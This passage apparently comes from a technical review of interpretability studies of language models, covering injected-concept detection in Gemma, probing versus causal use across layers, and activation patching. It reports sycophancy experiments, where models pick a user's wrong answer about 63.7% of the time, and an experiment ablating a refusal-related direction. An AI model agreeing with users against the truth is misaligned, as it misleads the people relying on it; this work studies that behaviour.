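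To find the components involved, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average in clean runs. Replacing the layer-45 MLP's output reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP was also the only component whose output significantly raised the rate of reported injections when copied from injected runs into clean ones. Replacing whole attention layers had little effect.

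### Gates that promote "No"

To look inside the MLPs, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output as a sum of features. Each feature has an activation a, which varies with the input, and a fixed output direction w. If u_Yes and u_No are the unembedding columns for the two answers, the feature's direct contribution to "Yes" over "No" is

a · w · (u_Yes − u_No)

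The researchers selected the 200 features with the most negative scores as candidate gates. They are concentrated in layers 45 to 61. In ordinary text, the top-ranked feature, at layer 45, is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". In the experiment, it was most active without an injection and became less active as the researchers added or subtracted more of the concept vector, so its activity plotted against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

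Resetting the top gates in injected runs to their values in clean runs lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into clean runs made the model report a nonexistent injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

The ability to name the concept largely survived the reset. When the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it complete the sentence, it named the right concept in 57.7% of cases before the reset and 46.2% after it.

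The 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no measurable causal effect. Resetting them in injected runs barely changed detection, and copying them into clean runs produced almost no detection. The injection therefore seems to work mainly by weakening a default "No". Similarly, the late MLPs in the Chinchilla model suppressed the top token less after an ablation, which restored much of its score.

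### How the replacement value changes the result

Macar and colleagues use "ablation" to mean resetting a gate to its activation without an injection. Each intervention adds (T − F)w to the MLP's output, where F is the feature's current activation and T is the target activation. Gates are most active without an injection, so the reset increases their activity and restores the "No" that the injection had weakened. Zero ablation would set T = 0 and remove the gate's contribution, which should have the opposite effect.

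Suppose the model answers "Yes" when the activity of a single gate is below 2. Without an injection, the activity is 4. Injecting concept A lowers it to 1, while injecting concept B lowers it only to 2.5, so only concept A makes the model answer "Yes".

| Gate activity | No injection | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −2, "No" | 1, "Yes" | −0.5, "No" |
| Reset to its clean value (4) | −2, "No" | −2, "No" | −2, "No" |
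| Set to the average of the three runs (2.5) | −0.5, "No" | −0.5, "No" | −0.5, "No" |
| Copied from concept A (1) | 1, "Yes" | 1, "Yes" | 1, "Yes" |
| Set to zero | 2, "Yes" | 2, "Yes" | 2, "Yes" |

The reset removes every detection, while zeroing the gate makes the model report an injection on every trial, including clean ones. Zero ablation therefore also destroys the model's ability to tell injected trials from clean ones. A researcher who looked only at injected trials would miss this, and would conclude from the reset that detection depends on the gate, but from zero ablation that detection survives without it or even improves.

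The prediction about zero ablation is inferred from how the gates work, and Macar and colleagues' experiments support it only indirectly. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into clean runs partly lowers their activity, and this alone produced false reports in up to a quarter of trials. The pretrained version of Gemma, before chat training, provides another hint. Its top gate has a much weaker upside-down V, and the model reported an injection on 42.3% of clean trials and about 40% of injected ones. However, pretrained and chat models differ in many other ways.

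Zeroing the real gates might also have less effect than in the example, because other features may promote "No" as well, and later layers could compensate. Setting 200 features to zero at once could also put the model in such an unusual state that it gives neither answer.

Detection mostly disappears when the gates are held at their clean values, so the drop in gate activity during an injection is causally necessary for detection. If the inference about zero ablation is right, accurate detection also depends on the gates being active when there is no injection.

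The gates are still regulatory. The same gates respond to many concepts and all push towards the same answer, and resetting them leaves most of the model's ability to name the concept intact. They affect whether the model reports an injection much more than they affect which concept it names.

The distinction is less clear for the yes-or-no answer. In the earlier threshold model, the late layer added the same amount on every prompt. Gemma's gates vary with the injection because they combine signals from earlier layers. They therefore help compute the answer as well as supply a default, although the evidence that an injection took place comes from outside the gates.

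### Features that carry the evidence

That evidence comes from features that Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers. They are most common in layer 38, just after the injection. A carrier becomes more active as the injection grows stronger, and its output direction reduces the gates' activity. Some carriers are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts, including several linked to interjections in informal text.

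The gates need several carriers because a single feature applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs. Along any one direction, its activity can therefore only rise or only fall. Two carriers that respond to opposite directions can together produce the upside-down V. If x is the strength of the injection, which is negative when the vector is subtracted, and b is the gate's normal activity, then

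g = b − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = b − |x|

as long as |x| is no larger than b. With b = 4, injections of strength 3 and −3 both lower the gate to 1.

The researchers checked the connection by resetting the carriers to their clean values while leaving the injection in place. Across six example concepts, the top gate's activity roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting features only weakly connected to the gate changed little. The gate's activity increased both for "trees", which the model detected 97% of the time, and for "monuments", which it never detected. Gemma's early layers therefore responded to "monuments", but apparently too weakly to suppress the gates enough for a "Yes".

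No small set of carriers is necessary for detection. Macar and colleagues had to reset about 441,000 of them to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, whereas resetting fewer than 200 gates had a larger effect. Resetting the carriers lowered naming from 57.7% to 38.3%, a bigger drop than resetting the gates caused, as one would expect if the carriers hold information about the concept.

Removing a few dozen carriers would probably have no measurable effect. A researcher who judged by necessity alone would attribute the behaviour to the gates and dismiss the carriers as irrelevant. The replacement value also matters less for carriers. Because they are less active in clean runs, resetting them and setting them to zero should both remove evidence.

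The evidence that the carriers are sufficient is weak. Copying all of them from injected runs into clean ones raised detection to only about 10.5%, possibly because the researchers changed features only at the last token of the prompt, while later attention layers could still bring in information from earlier positions. The transcoders may also have missed part of the signal. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the model's own computation.

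### A direction related to refusal

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and they often deny having thoughts or internal states. Macar and colleagues suspected that the same training suppresses accurate reports of an injection. When they removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Detection started lower here because they used half the usual injection strength. The gap between detections and false positives also widened in four smaller or similarly sized models, although the gain varied greatly. Removing random directions of matched size mostly gave no improvement.

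Unlike the gate reset, this intervention removed something, and the behaviour became more frequent. The increase could reflect a simple change of threshold rather than a better ability to distinguish injected trials from clean ones. Adding about 2.7 to the log-odds of a "Yes" raises a detection rate of 10.8% to 63.8%, and raises a false-positive rate of about 0.5% to 7.3%. A rate as low as 0.5% could easily appear as zero in a hundred clean trials. This calculation is rough because it pools concepts with very different detection rates.

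The refusal-related direction and the gates seem to be separate regulators. With the direction removed, the top gates still showed the upside-down V, and layer 45 still had the most influential MLP.

### A general shift towards "Yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question, whether or not it has detected anything. The absence of false positives on clean trials doesn't rule this out, because those trials contain no injection.

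*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. A strong injection at layer 0 raised "Yes" relative to "No" by 3.19 logits when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 logits for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts correlated at 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the apparent detection in that model was entirely a general shift toward "Yes".

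Macar and colleagues offer evidence that Gemma's detection doesn't depend only on concept vectors pointing along a single "Yes" direction, because a vector and its exact opposite can both trigger it. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model often detected, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the result and its opposite separately. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of concepts that the model rarely detected.

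This rules out a single linear direction as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out every kind of general shift. The gates are active before "no" in ordinary text, so suppressing them might also make Gemma less likely to answer "No" to unrelated questions. Injecting the same vectors while asking Gemma those questions would test this directly.

Tasks without a yes-or-no answer avoid the problem because a general preference for "Yes" cannot help the model choose the right answer. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the same Llama model which sentence contained it. Accuracy reached 88% for injections at layer 2, where chance was 10%, but fell to chance for injections beyond layer 8.

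Zou and colleagues used a similar task with ten words and the additional option "none". Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B chose the correct position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average. In each model, the researchers found 32 attention heads that affected whether it reported a position at all. These gate heads were in layers 17–23 of 36 in Qwen, 13–16 of 32 in Llama and 21–28 of 48 in Gemma. One or two heads in a later layer, which the researchers call router heads, influenced which position the model reported.

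Zou and colleagues separated the two roles by copying gate heads from a run with an injection at one position, and router heads from a run with an injection at another, into a clean run. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their clean values suppressed position reports even when the router heads still carried the injected signal.

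This supports a distinction between whether a model reports a change and what it reports, although the components differ from those in Gemma3-27B. Zou and colleagues' gates are attention heads nearer the middle of the network, whereas Macar and colleagues found that no single attention layer had much effect. One likely reason is that locating an injection requires the model to carry information between positions.

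### What the model detects, and which models detect it

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models may detect anything unusual rather than injections in particular. They compared injections with prompts that told the model to be obsessed with a concept without changing its activations. When Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real injection, 48.5% of prompt-only trials and none of the ordinary trials.

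Lindsey had already suggested that the ability might rest on anomaly detection. The gates fit this explanation too, since they could become less active in many unusual states, whatever the cause. The objection is a good reason not to treat a "Yes" as evidence that the model monitors its own activations. But the gates still regulate the answer even if the evidence concerns anomalies in general.

In a failed replication, an independent researcher injected two concepts into Llama-3.1-405B and found no successes in 400 trials. A reply counted as a success only if it reported the injection, named the concept, did so immediately and remained coherent. This result counts against the idea that every large chat model has the ability.

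But several large chat models from outside Anthropic detect injections. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel reproduced the basic pattern of detection in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, and Macar and colleagues found it in Qwen3-235B. The failed replication also used a stricter criterion than detection alone, and it tested only two concepts, a small sample given that detection in Gemma ranged from 0% to 100% between concepts. The researcher ran the model with reduced numerical precision, which may have affected the result.

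Even a reliable null result in Llama-3.1-405B would have two possible explanations. The model may have no features that respond to the injection as Gemma's carriers do, or it may have them but fail to suppress its default "No". Both cases would produce the same answers, but measuring the internal features with and without an injection could distinguish them.

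## Information that is readable late but used earlier

A probe can often decode a variable from a late layer after the model has finished using it. Whatever an early layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it. Deleting the variable after its last use has no effect on the output, even if the deletion is complete and nothing compensates for it.

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates. An early layer writes a number x into the first. A middle layer writes 1 into the second if x is above 0 and −1 otherwise, and the output depends only on the second coordinate. A probe can still read x exactly at the last layer, but the model uses x only in the middle layer. Deleting x before that layer ruins the output, while deleting it afterwards has no effect.

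A null result at a late layer therefore does not rule out that earlier layers used the information. Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer without reducing its performance. This showed that the output step did not depend on the boundaries, but an earlier layer might have.

Information can also go unused at a position because attention has already copied it to other tokens. Editing the original position after that is too late to change what later positions received. After the last layer, the state at an earlier position can affect later tokens only through the token the model generated from it.

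### Nesting depth in bracket sequences

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* probably contains an example of a finished computation. Its two-layer models have one attention head per layer and learn which bracket can close next. After "([{", for instance, it has to be "}". Nesting depth can help a model find the answer, because the bracket to close is always the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Depth alone isn't enough, since "([{" and "(((" both have a depth of 3 but need different closing brackets.

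In the trained models, attention in the second layer placed at least 98% of its weight on that opening bracket, compared with about 1.3% for evenly spread attention. Blocking this link lowered accuracy by 96.7 points on bracket pairs at least ten positions apart, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points. Deleting the directions from which a probe could read depth did not lower accuracy on the harder test sets.

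The paper concludes that the model encodes depth without using it for prediction, but its other experiments support a narrower claim. Intervening on the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, showed that the decodable directions help direct attention to the right bracket. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one restored no correct answers when done before the second layer's attention, and all of them when done after it. The model therefore probably uses depth to find the opening bracket and then needs only that bracket's type.

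A small model trained on subject–verb agreement showed a similar pattern. Blocking the attention link from the verb to its subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. Both tasks depend on finding a single earlier token, which favours a mechanism with one critical link. Tasks that combine several variables may show a smaller gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses.

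### Reading by later token positions

The clearest evidence that information moves to later tokens comes from Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, who studied how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. A conversation might ask "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured the log-odds ℓ of "Yes" for the second question, q₂. The effect of the first answer, called the coupling, is

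κ = ℓ(q₂ | first answer Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | first answer No)

The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so the whole effect must originate there. To find out when it leaves that token, Armstrong took the difference between the token's residual-stream states in the two conversations and added it to the "No" conversation at one layer. From that layer on, the token carried the "Yes" state. If e is the change that this patch causes in the second answer, the share of the coupling that the patch reproduces is the slope of a line through the origin, fitted across question pairs:

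share = Σ κe / Σ κ²

The share is 1 when the whole effect still passes through the answer token at that depth and 0 when none of it does.

Imagine a 30-layer model in which later positions copy half of the effect from the answer token at layer 10, three-tenths at layer 15 and the remaining fifth at layer 20. If the contributions simply add up, patching or deleting the answer at that token would give these results:

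| Layer of the edit | Share reproduced by the patch | Share left after deletion | Answer readable at the token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 17 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The answer is equally readable in every row. Deleting it at layer 25 leaves the behaviour intact, even though the behaviour depends entirely on that token.

Armstrong measured this profile in 22 open models from four families, with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The share starts at 1 and falls with depth in all four families. In the Qwen models, it stays near 1 for the first 35–65% of the layers and then drops steeply. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, it begins to fall after 15–30% of the layers and declines gradually. Reading isn't always complete by the end. In the final layers of Llama-3.1-70B, about 18% of the effect still comes from the answer token.

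In late layers, the state at the answer token still predicts the model's behaviour well, even though little of one answer's effect on another passes through it. For each question, Armstrong computed the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" at that token. The more similar the directions for two questions, the more strongly one answer tends to pull the other the same way. This relationship is near zero at the input, strengthens over the first half of the network and stays strong to the last layer. In the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation reached 0.83 at around layer 51, but patching the state there reproduced only 13% of the effect.

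Attention heads at later positions account for much of the effect. Armstrong copied the outputs of ten selected heads from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation, at every position after the first answer. This reproduced the entire effect in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28–40% of it in the two largest. Copying ten random heads reproduced at most 10%.

Reading the state at the answer token doesn't show how later positions will use it. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the first answer shifted the second in the same direction for 12% of question pairs when the system prompt described a survey respondent, and for 81% when it described a helpful assistant.

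### Number magnitude

Evidence about numbers is suggestive but weaker. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) recorded how several language models represent 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the second half of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, the distances between activations closely followed a logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. The rank correlation with this scale reached 0.93–0.96 at the best layers.

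Cacioli tested whether the model uses this arrangement by fitting a direction that tracks the logarithm of a number and shifting activations along it while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern is weaker, the shift changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 points on average. This was 4.07 times the effect of shifts along random directions, and larger shifts had larger effects. At layer 23, where the pattern is strongest, the effect was only 1.22 times that of random directions and did not grow with the size of the shift.

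Cacioli suggests that early layers hold magnitude in a form that the comparison uses, while late layers organise it for predicting the next token. This agrees with Zhu, Dai and Sui's earlier observation, which Cacioli cites, that late layers retain number values without using them. But if Cacioli's shifts affected only the number tokens, where the study measured the logarithmic pattern, a simpler explanation is that later positions may already have copied the numbers by layer 23.

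The null result in late layers has other possible explanations. Cacioli acknowledges that these layers may use magnitude nonlinearly or spread it across several subspaces, and shifting activations along one direction would detect neither. The direction is also uncertain, because 26 numbers are far too few to determine a unique direction in 4,096 dimensions. The experiment also tests whether a shift is enough to change the answer, not whether the model needs the information.

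The contrast is also less clear in Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. The effect there was 2.85 times that of random directions at layer 13 and 2.29 times at layer 22. Cacioli ran these comparisons as an exploratory follow-up after the preregistered test failed because the models answered almost every question correctly. The paper gives two figures for the average change at layer 23 in Llama, 0.1 and 1.1 points, so the absolute size of the late effect is unclear.

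Another of Cacioli's results shows more directly that a model can have orderly geometry without using it. Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning had an equally strong logarithmic pattern, with a correlation of 0.95, but it answered the comparison questions at chance because it could not follow the instructions.

### Where a probe reads best and where deletion hurts most

The earlier bracket-depth results for Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M come from a layer-by-layer comparison in which Jiang also tested the larger Pythia-410M. Each drop is a percentage of the model's accuracy above chance.

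| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Drop from deletion there | Layer with the largest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

In Pythia-410M too, the probe was most accurate well after the layer where deletion did the most damage. The data don't support the conclusion that Pythia-160M uses bracket depth at layer 7 and only retains it at layer 11.

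First, the best layer for the probe is poorly defined. In Pythia-160M, the probe's accuracy was at or near its maximum from layer 6 onward, so tiny differences determine which layer scores highest. Jiang therefore also identified the first layer at which accuracy is within half a point of the maximum. In Pythia-160M this was between layers 6 and 10, depending on the training run, which is close to the layer where deletion did the most damage. In Mamba-130M it was between layers 20 and 23, still slightly later than layer 19.

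Second, these models must use bracket depth in their last layer, because it is the required output. In Mamba-130M, only the normalisation and the output head follow layer 23, so the head must obtain the answer from that layer's state. Deleting the probe's direction there reduced performance by only 0.7%, so the head evidently uses other directions.

Deleting a single direction therefore measures fragility, meaning how much performance drops when the model loses one linear form of a variable. It does not show whether the model needs the variable in some form. A layer with several copies of an essential variable can be less fragile than a layer with one copy. To compare how necessary a variable is at different depths, researchers would have to erase it thoroughly at every layer, and Jiang's erasure in the pretrained models was usually incomplete even at one layer.

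Fragility also depends on how many directions the researcher deletes. When Jiang removed all ten directions that the probe used for bracket depth, the largest drop rose from 30.2% to 46.4% in Pythia-160M and from 46.3% to 54.0% in Mamba-130M.

The gap between the two peaks did not appear on every task. In Pythia-160M, both peaks were at layer 11 for Parity and S3, although the largest drops were only 3.6% and 1.7%. In Mamba-130M, no layer on either task showed a drop at least three times as large as the drop from a random direction.

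### Features that matter late

Some late information affects the output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested this with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few active directions. They selected features tied to a single token, such as "Manhattan", and removed them one at a time by subtracting each one's contribution from the residual stream. They measured the change in that token's logit wherever the feature had been active.

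At 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, removing the features lowered the logit significantly more than removing control features did. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the average reduction grew from 0.020 logits in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last quarter with features from GemmaScope autoencoders, and from 0.006 to 0.182 with features from BatchTopK autoencoders.

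Removing early features barely changed the final logit, but it caused 7 to 16 times as much disruption to logit-lens readings at later layers as removing late features did.

Removing a single-token feature, one chosen for its link to a particular token, might lower that token's logit simply because the feature points in a similar direction to the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Cho and colleagues therefore used as controls the ordinary features they could find that were most closely aligned with the embedding. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, removing a single-token feature lowered the logit by 0.475 on average, compared with 0.035 for the controls. The controls were usually less closely aligned than the single-token features, so alignment may still explain part of the difference. A change in one token's logit also need not change what the model writes.

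The depth at which necessity appears to peak depends on the autoencoder. In Gemma-2-2B, the statistical evidence was strongest from layer 20 onward for GemmaScope features and between layers 6 and 9 for BatchTopK features. But the average damage tended to grow with depth for both types, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.97.

The two measures can disagree because statistical significance depends on the number of features as well as the size of their effects, so a small average effect can be highly significant when there are many features. BatchTopK supplied more than 300 single-token features at each of layers 6 to 9, but only 83 to 166 at each layer from 20 onward.

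The choice of autoencoder also changes the size of the damage at a fixed layer. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for the token "al" lowered its logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. At layer 1, Cho and colleagues compared autoencoders of equal size and found that the average damage fell from 0.152 logits when 25 features could be active at once to 0.036 when 100 could. This is probably because the information about a token can be spread across more features, which makes each one less important.

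The late increase isn't universal either. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, with features from a third family, LlamaScope, average damage was largest at layer 1 (1.828 logits) and had fallen to 0.276 by layer 29. Both the model and the autoencoder differ from those in the Gemma experiments, so this result doesn't show which caused the reversal.

### What a claim about depth must specify

A statement such as "this variable matters most at layer 9" is incomplete without the unit of ablation, which could be one direction, a subspace, an autoencoder feature, an attention link or a whole activation. Each unit can produce a different profile across layers in the same network. In the bracket-sequence models, deleting the depth directions had no effect, while blocking one attention link destroyed performance.

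A researcher making the claim also has to state how they chose the unit. For a direction, they have to name the probe and the data used to fit it. For an autoencoder feature, they have to identify the autoencoder, including its type, its size and how many features it allows to be active.

The token positions and number of layers ablated matter just as much. When Armstrong deleted one shared direction at the first answer token and at a single layer, 16–88% of the coupling remained in the instruction-tuned models. Deleting the direction at every position, across all the layers where later tokens read it, left at most 17% in any model. The second test is better evidence that the behaviour depends on the direction, but it can't show where, because it also removes the direction from the second question. In Qwen3-4B, it also reversed a third of the answers to questions asked on their own, so the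 direction affects the model's general tendency to say yes or no as well.

Finally, "most" should be defined by a specific measure, because the layer with the strongest statistical evidence may differ from the one with the largest average change in a logit, and neither has to be the layer where accuracy falls furthest.

A null result from a late-layer ablation usually supports only a narrow claim. If a researcher deletes a direction at one token from layer 25 of 30 onward and the answer doesn't change, the model did not need that direction at that token in those layers. Repeating the deletion at earlier layers, and then at later token positions, can show whether the model had already used the information or had moved it elsewhere.

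## What patching late layers shows

Ablation tests what a model can do without some of its late-layer activity, while activation patching copies that activity into another run to test whether it is enough to change the answer. Some studies use patching to argue that models compute certain decisions in their late layers.

### How activation patching works

The method needs two prompts that lead to different answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with two landmarks:

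1. Run the model on the donor prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store one activation, such as the residual stream at the last token after a given layer.
2. Run the model on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but replace the same activation with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and see whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If the patched run outputs "Paris", the patched activation was sufficient to produce that answer in that run. This sufficiency depends on the context, because everything outside the patch still comes from the target prompt. The patch also removes the target run's original activation at that point.

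### Two arguments for late decisions

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach small models tic-tac-toe. They then patched the best one, the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 100 pairs of boards. The boards in a pair had the same player to move and differed only in the position of one opposing piece. Each board had a single best move, which differed between the two.

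Without a patch, the model played the target board's best move in 72 pairs and the donor board's in 10. When Nagar and Tan patched the residual stream at the answer position at layer 25, the model played the donor board's best move in 66 pairs. With an unrelated donor board, the number was only 12. The original patch had no effect on the model's behaviour at layers 13, 17 and 21. They conclude that the model turns the board into a move in its late layers.

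Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, make a similar argument about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with or without an opening that endorsed a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". With the opening, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average.

To see when this preference appears, they applied the logit lens at every layer and scored each option x by its logit ℓ_x relative to the highest and lowest of the four:

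score(x) = (ℓ_x − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores with and without the user's opinion in the prompt began to separate at around layer 16. By about layer 19, the user's answer was ahead when the prompt contained the opinion. The full next-token distributions diverged later.

Wang and colleagues then patched layer 32 in both directions. Copying the activation from the plain prompt into the prompt with the opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. They conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

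### A patch can carry a finished answer

The main objection to both arguments is that a late patch may simply copy an answer the donor run has already computed. Only the normalisation and the unembedding follow the last layer, so replacing the whole residual stream at the final token after that layer must reproduce the donor's output exactly. This is true of any model on any task, so the result can't show where the model computed the answer.

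A sharp change in the effect of patching between layers doesn't prove that the model computes the answer there. Suppose a model computes its answer at an earlier token by layer 10, and attention copies it to the final token at layer 23. Patching the final token at layers 13, 17 and 21 would have no effect, while patching it at layer 25 would transfer the answer. The experiment would show when the answer reached the final token, but the model would have computed it more than ten layers earlier.

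### Making the donor's value pass through the target's table

A better test leaves the model something to compute after the patch. Mazaheri (2026) did this with the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B in *Gathered, Not Admitted*. Each prompt contained a table that assigned letters to four languages, followed by a short passage in one of them. The model had to give the letter for the passage's language.

Suppose the target passage is in Japanese, and the target's table assigns K to Japanese and V to Swedish. The donor passage is in Swedish, but the donor's table assigns a different letter to Swedish. If the patch transfers the language, the model should look up Swedish in the target's table and answer V. If it transfers only the donor's finished answer, the model usually should not answer V.

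Mazaheri patched the residual stream at the last 12 tokens of the prompt and recorded which of the target's four letters the model preferred. The effect is the rate of the predicted letter (V in the example) minus the average rate of the two other wrong letters. If a patch made the model guess at random, the effect would average zero. The table shows results for 150 pairs, and the ranges cover three random assignments of donors to targets.

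| Patched layer | Effect (percentage points) | Target's original answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | none | 91–93% |
| 36 | 7 to 11 | 81% |
| 39 | 30 to 40 | 55% |
| 42 | 32 to 38 | 53% |
| 45 | 23 to 34 | 45% |
| 48–57 | 14 to 32 | 17–21% |

Mazaheri treats only layers 36 to 42 as usable. Patches at deeper layers still favoured the predicted letter, but task accuracy fell from 92% without a patch to about 20%. Mazaheri attributes the effects of these deeper patches to wholesale copying.

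However, low accuracy is an imperfect sign that a patch damaged the model. Accuracy here means that the model keeps the target's original answer, so a patch that transferred the language perfectly would reduce it to zero. How often the model chose the other two wrong letters is a better measure of damage. Judging from the figures, it chose each of them about 4% of the time after a patch at layer 42, but about 20% of the time from layer 48 onward. The latter rate is close to guessing, which indicates that the deep patches did damage the model.

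Evidence of copying appears only near the end of the network. In 8 of 60 pairs, the predicted letter was also the donor's own answer. Excluding those pairs lowered how often the model output the predicted letter at layer 57 from 36.7% to 28.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. At layer 48 the rate hardly changed, from 48.3% to 48.1%, so copied letters can't explain the effect there.

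In the 62-layer gemma-4-31B-it, the only usable layer was 37, where the effect was 11 to 17 points. At layer 40, the effect rose to 55–65 points, while accuracy fell to 9–15%. Mazaheri calls the layer 40 result copying too, but a more complete transfer of the language would produce much the same result.

The language may be present before layer 36 even though patching there has no effect. When Mazaheri patched Qwen at layer 33, the donor's language had disappeared from the question's last token by layers 46 to 51. About half of the signal survived when the patch was at layer 36, and nearly all of it survived when the patch was at layer 39 or later. The target passage is still in the prompt, so later attention layers may attend to it again and restore the original language. Mazaheri favours this explanation but did not test it by blocking access to the passage.

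*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) applies the same logic to a task with a known rule. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a series of moves, then changed the internal value of the current state at layer 12 of 28. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after control edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the model was computing from the edited state.

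### How the language reaches the question

The title *Gathered, Not Admitted* refers to two accounts of how the language becomes available for the answer. Attention may gather it from elsewhere in the prompt, or it may be present at the question from the start and a gate may admit it to later processing.

To compare them, Mazaheri used the Jacobian lens. This resembles the logit lens but first applies an average linear map from the layer's activations to those of the final layer. The strength of the signal is

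L = −log₁₀(1 + number of tokens ranked above the language's name)

Patching the residual stream at layer 39 raised L for the donor's language by about 1.9 on average, at least 17 times as much as patching any tested component below layer 36. Patching only the attention output at layer 39 raised L by about 1.6, while patching that layer's MLP output lowered it. The attention output carried about a sixteenth as much of the language signal when the question was only whether the passage contained a question mark.

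These results support the idea that attention does the gathering, at least at the question's position. As Mazaheri acknowledges, they don't rule out a gate that controls the amount that attention gathers.

### Similar readouts with different effects

A component can shift what the lens decodes without changing the answer much. Mazaheri patched the residual stream, the attention output and a single attention head at layer 39 on the same 80 pairs. These patches raised L for the donor's language by similar amounts (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63, respectively).

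The patches' effects on the answer differed 7.4-fold. Patching the residual stream raised the predicted letter's margin over the other wrong letters by 2.56, while patching the attention output or the head raised it by less than 0.5. The model switched to the predicted letter in 29 pairs after the residual-stream patch, in one after the attention patch and in none after the head patch.

The attention output is one of many contributions to the residual stream at layer 39. Even patching all 14 attention and MLP outputs that Mazaheri tested between layers 36 and 42 produced an effect of only 2.5 points, compared with 42.5 for patching the residual stream at layer 42. This shows that a large shift in a readout is poor evidence of a large effect on behaviour. It doesn't show that the individual outputs are irrelevant, because they may be inconsistent with the rest of the target run.

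The language itself accounts for part of the transfer. At layer 39, removing the lens's direction for the donor's language from the patched activation lowered the rate of the predicted letter by 11 to 19 points. Removing a random direction that made up the same share of the activation's length made almost no difference.

### The selective cost of ablating layer 39

Mazaheri also tested whether the model needs the residual stream at layer 39 by replacing it, at the same 12 positions, with its average over other prompts of the same type. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for this replacement and for zero ablation.

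| Task | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | −60 | −44 |
| Give the letter for the language | −12 | −64 |
| Say whether there is a question mark | +8 | −50 |

Mean ablation harmed only the tasks that require the language. Zero ablation harmed all three tasks, presumably because it also removed the average activation. The selective harm from mean ablation is good evidence that the part of the residual stream that varies across inputs matters for identifying the language.

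The evidence does not show that attention at layer 39 is necessary. Mean ablation of its output lowered accuracy by only 2 points on each of the two language tasks, and neither drop was clearly different from zero. Other layers may gather the same information, or later layers may make up for the loss.

### Different donors, different components

The choice of donors can also change which components appear to matter. In a second task, where the model tracked objects as they swapped places, Mazaheri patched 42 components using four random assignments of donors to targets. After correction for multiple comparisons, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components had significant effects under the four assignments, but only 14 had significant effects under all of them.

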